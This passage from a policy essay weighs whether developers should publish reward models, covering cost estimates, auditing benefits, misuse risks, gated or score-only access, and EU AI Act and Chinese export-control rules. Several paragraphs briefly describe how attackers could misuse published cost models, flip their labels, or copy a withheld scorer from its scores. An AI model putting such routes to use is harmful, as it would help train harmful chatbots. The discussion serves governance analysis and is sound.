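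### What a substitute would cost

A general language model can serve as a judge without further training, but each judgment costs money. Skywork budgeted $0.01 to $0.05 per language-model label for a small version of its filtering process. At those prices, the about 111,000 scores used in Amazon's final training stage would cost between $1,100 and $5,600, or more if the judge had to compare responses in pairs.

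Training a new reward model on public preference data can be cheaper. Malik and colleagues used 64 processor-hours for a single training run of an 8B model on their data. At the February 2024 price of $1.80 per processor-hour given by Kapoor and colleagues, that run would cost about $115. The price is out of date and applies to an older kind of processor, but even at three times that price, the run would cost about $350.

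A larger run can be estimated with two formulas from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). One puts training compute at roughly six operations per parameter per token. The other multiplies the number of processors by their running time, peak speed and average utilization. Together they give

$$\text{processor-hours} \approx \frac{6PD}{3600\,H\,U}$$

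where *P* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens, *H* the processor's peak speed in operations per second and *U* the share of that speed it achieves. Suppose a developer trains an 8B reward model once on 26 million pairs, as many as Skywork used, and each prompt with its response has 1,000 tokens. *D* is then 52 billion. On H100 processors at 50% utilization, the run would take about 1,400 hours and cost $2,500 to $7,600 at the same two prices. Real runs are often less efficient.

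Good data costs much more than the computing. At Skywork's estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 per human label, 100,000 labels would cost $10,000 to $70,000, not counting language models or project staff. An ordinary open reward model is therefore easy to replace, but the best ones are hard to replace unless their developers also release the data.

PKU-Alignment released the data behind its cost models. Anyone with those data and a suitable base model could probably train a replacement for a few hundred dollars, so withdrawing the original weights now would achieve little.

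### The case for openness

The argument for publishing reward models predates most of these models. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) point out that developers use reward models to turn human preferences into a training target, yet outsiders could examine only the finished chatbot. Outsiders with access to a closed chatbot can look for prompts that make it misbehave, but they can't test a private reward model in the same way. The company may then reuse that reward model, with its faults, to train its next chatbot.

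A reward model is also simpler to test in some ways, because it returns a score instead of text that someone has to read. Lambert and colleagues propose comparing its scores for potentially harmful passages with those for neutral ones, and searching for text that gets unexpectedly high or low scores. The Oxford researchers later did much of this with open models and found faults that the developers had not reported, such as very low scores for the names of some minority groups.

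DPO removes the separate reward model. Lambert and colleagues warn that this could hide the values a developer is training into a chatbot, although removing a step might also reduce errors. Outsiders can at least examine a published reward model.

Kapoor and colleagues describe other benefits of open weights in general. Users can process confidential text on their own machines, and more people can decide what counts as acceptable behavior. For instance, a developer who disagrees with Skywork's idea of a good answer can retrain the model to favor other answers.

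They also expect open models to reduce monoculture, the dependence of many products on one model, because users can adapt them. Evidence from open reward models only weakly supports this, since use is concentrated in two models and many of the others share a base model or training data. Publication makes variety possible, but a free and convenient model can also discourage developers from building their own.

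A stronger objection is that auditing an open model such as Skywork's reveals little about the private reward models used to train the leading chatbots. Lambert and colleagues' argument therefore applies most strongly to those private models.

### The case for restraint

The main argument against publication is that developers can't reverse it or easily monitor how the model is used. A developer who discovers a dangerous use can stop offering the model for download but cannot delete existing copies or prevent people from sharing them. Kapoor and colleagues note that developers do not normally see how people use open weights, particularly on private machines. A lack of reported misuse is therefore weak evidence that none has occurred.

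Testing a reward model on its own before release may also miss the danger. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that people can combine individually safe models to do harm that no single model could do. This matters especially for scalar reward models, which output only a score and so cannot produce a harmful answer. They become dangerous only when someone pairs them with a policy, and a stronger policy may appear years after the reward model. A developer would have to test likely combinations and repeat the tests as new models come out, though by then it could no longer withdraw the weights.

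Developers also need people to make these assessments. *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models* (Hashemi, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that language models disagreed strongly when rating how research products could be misused, and concluded that human evaluation is essential.

Restraint makes most sense for scorers that contain scarce expert knowledge, such as toxicity predictors.

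OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not appear to have publicly explained why they keep their chatbots' reward models private. They may want to protect expensive preference data from competitors, make it harder for people to find answers that the models overrate, or avoid embarrassing discoveries about what the models favor. NVIDIA's releases show that publishing reward models can suit a large company, but NVIDIA mainly sells the processors that run such models, so it has less to lose by giving the models away.

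### Between full release and none

One compromise is to release weights only to people who identify themselves and accept conditions, much as Shi and colleagues planned to do with their data. The developer can then warn recipients if someone finds a fault, but cannot stop them from sharing the weights. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model, released in 2023, as evidence that such restrictions are hard to enforce. An approval process also delays honest users and can favor well-known institutions over independent researchers.

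Providing scores online gives the developer more control than publishing the model, but a simple quota would not separate audits from attacks, because a quota large enough for an audit would also allow a substantial training run. The Oxford method needs about 128,000 to 256,000 scores to test one model with one question, more than Amazon used for its entire final training stage.

The developer could instead look at what the requests contain. The Oxford researchers submitted single words and fragments, whereas someone training a policy would submit full responses. But a safety researcher and an attacker would both submit harmful responses to a cost model. Kapoor and colleagues describe a similar problem with closed models that search for software flaws, where the provider can monitor requests but cannot reliably tell a defender from an attacker.

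A developer that offers score-only access could still enable some of the research that requires full weights by giving them to a few independent auditors. The public would then depend on the developer's choice of auditors and on their freedom to publish what they find.

Publishing preference data without weights lets honest developers train a reward model to match their policy, and lets outsiders check the labels. For ordinary preferences, this may be more useful than publishing only the weights, as Skywork did with its V2 models. Withholding the weights offers little protection when the data concerns harm, because an attacker can swap the labels or train a new cost model with little compute.

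A developer could also publish ordinary reward models and withhold those that score harm. Withholding all of them would take away a tool for safety training, and attackers could still use other scorers. It would be more sensible to withhold a scorer only when it contains scarce expert knowledge, and to keep its training data private too. Offering such a model through a service that returns only scores would be a poor alternative, since an attacker could train a copy on enough of them.

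Documentation can accompany any of these choices. Lambert and colleagues recommend *Reward Reports*, documents that developers of reinforcement learning systems update as they revise a system and its goals. They also want users to know which preferences a model should reflect. A useful report on a published reward model would name the base model and data sources, include the annotators' instructions, and give benchmark results by subject as well as an overall score. It would also list known failures, such as a preference for long answers or trouble with precise instructions.

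Publishing a list of a reward model's failures could help someone exploit them, but anyone with the weights can already search for them. For most reward models, the benefit of warning honest users seems to outweigh this risk. Kapoor and colleagues also urge developers of open models to state which safety measures they have taken and which they leave to users. For example, a developer could say that nobody has tested a reward model's medical judgments and that users should do so before using it to train a health chatbot.

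### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. As a simpler first test, the European Commission considers a model likely to qualify if it was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate language or turn text into images or video.

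A scalar reward model returns only a number, so it probably falls outside the definition. The Commission says a chess model would not qualify even if its training took 10²⁴ operations. The comparison is imperfect because a scalar reward model contains most of a language model. Lambert and colleagues note that some reward models can still generate text, and the GRM models are trained to preserve that ability.

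Generative reward models are more likely to qualify because they write language and many of their base models will have passed the compute threshold, which an 8B model reaches after about 2.1 trillion training tokens. The European Commission excludes models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech. For the same reason, it might exclude a reward model that could only judge answers, but one built from a capable chat model may still be able to do many other things.

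Even if a reward model qualifies, its publisher may not be responsible for it under the Act. Under the Commission's test, someone who modifies another provider's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model is 3.3 × 10²² operations. The run on 26 million pairs estimated above would take about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, less than a tenth of that threshold. The test applies to outside modifiers, so it doesn't settle whether a company such as NVIDIA is responsible for a reward model it builds from its own language model.

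The EU AI Act exempts providers that release general-purpose models under a free and open-source license from some duties, unless the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". Exempt providers do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and downstream developers or, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. That summary would be valuable for a model such as Skywork-Reward-V2, whose exact training data remain unpublished.

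To qualify for the exemption, a model must have a license that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it. A research-only restriction, like the one on NVIDIA's BRRM, would probably disqualify a model. But the European Commission allows developers to verify users' identities, provided they do not discriminate unfairly, and to prohibit uses that pose a significant risk to public safety or fundamental rights. A developer could therefore require identity checks for access to a cost model and forbid its use to train harmful chatbots without losing the exemption.

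The Act's duties can apply even to a model labelled "research". The Act excludes models used for research before they reach the market, but uploading one to a public repository can count as placing it on the market, even if downloads are free. To count, the supply must also be part of a commercial activity, so a university group might have a stronger case than a company for falling outside the Act.

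The guidelines mention reward models in a different context, calculating a policy's total training compute. A developer does not have to count the compute used to train the reward model. But if the developer generates 100 private responses and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100.

The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring earlier models into compliance. If the Act covers Skywork-Reward-V2, the 2027 deadline would apply, since the models came out in July 2025. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. As of early December 2026, there was no known ruling on a published reward model.

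### China's draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of their list of controlled technologies. According to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), the draft, Announcement No. 48, adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. It would ban exports of 14 of the new technologies and require a license for the other 26.

China prohibits exporting the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. A reward model trained on public chatbot comparisons seems to fall outside that ban, but its developer would still need an export license if it contained a restricted technology.

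AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology but not access through APIs. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The weights that Skywork, InternLM and Alibaba have already published should therefore remain available, but a future release might need approval.

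ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed a registration process in October to release models openly and license them overseas. The report relies on a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster. It is unclear how the ministries would classify a reward model, and no decision about one was known as of early December.

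The two sets of rules could give a Chinese developer conflicting incentives. Under the draft, it could sell scores to foreign customers through an online service without an export license, but it might need one to publish new weights. The EU's open-source exemption covers only developers who publish their weights. If Chinese laboratories responded by offering only scores, foreign developers could still use the laboratories' new reward models for training, but researchers would not have the weights they need to study how those models work.
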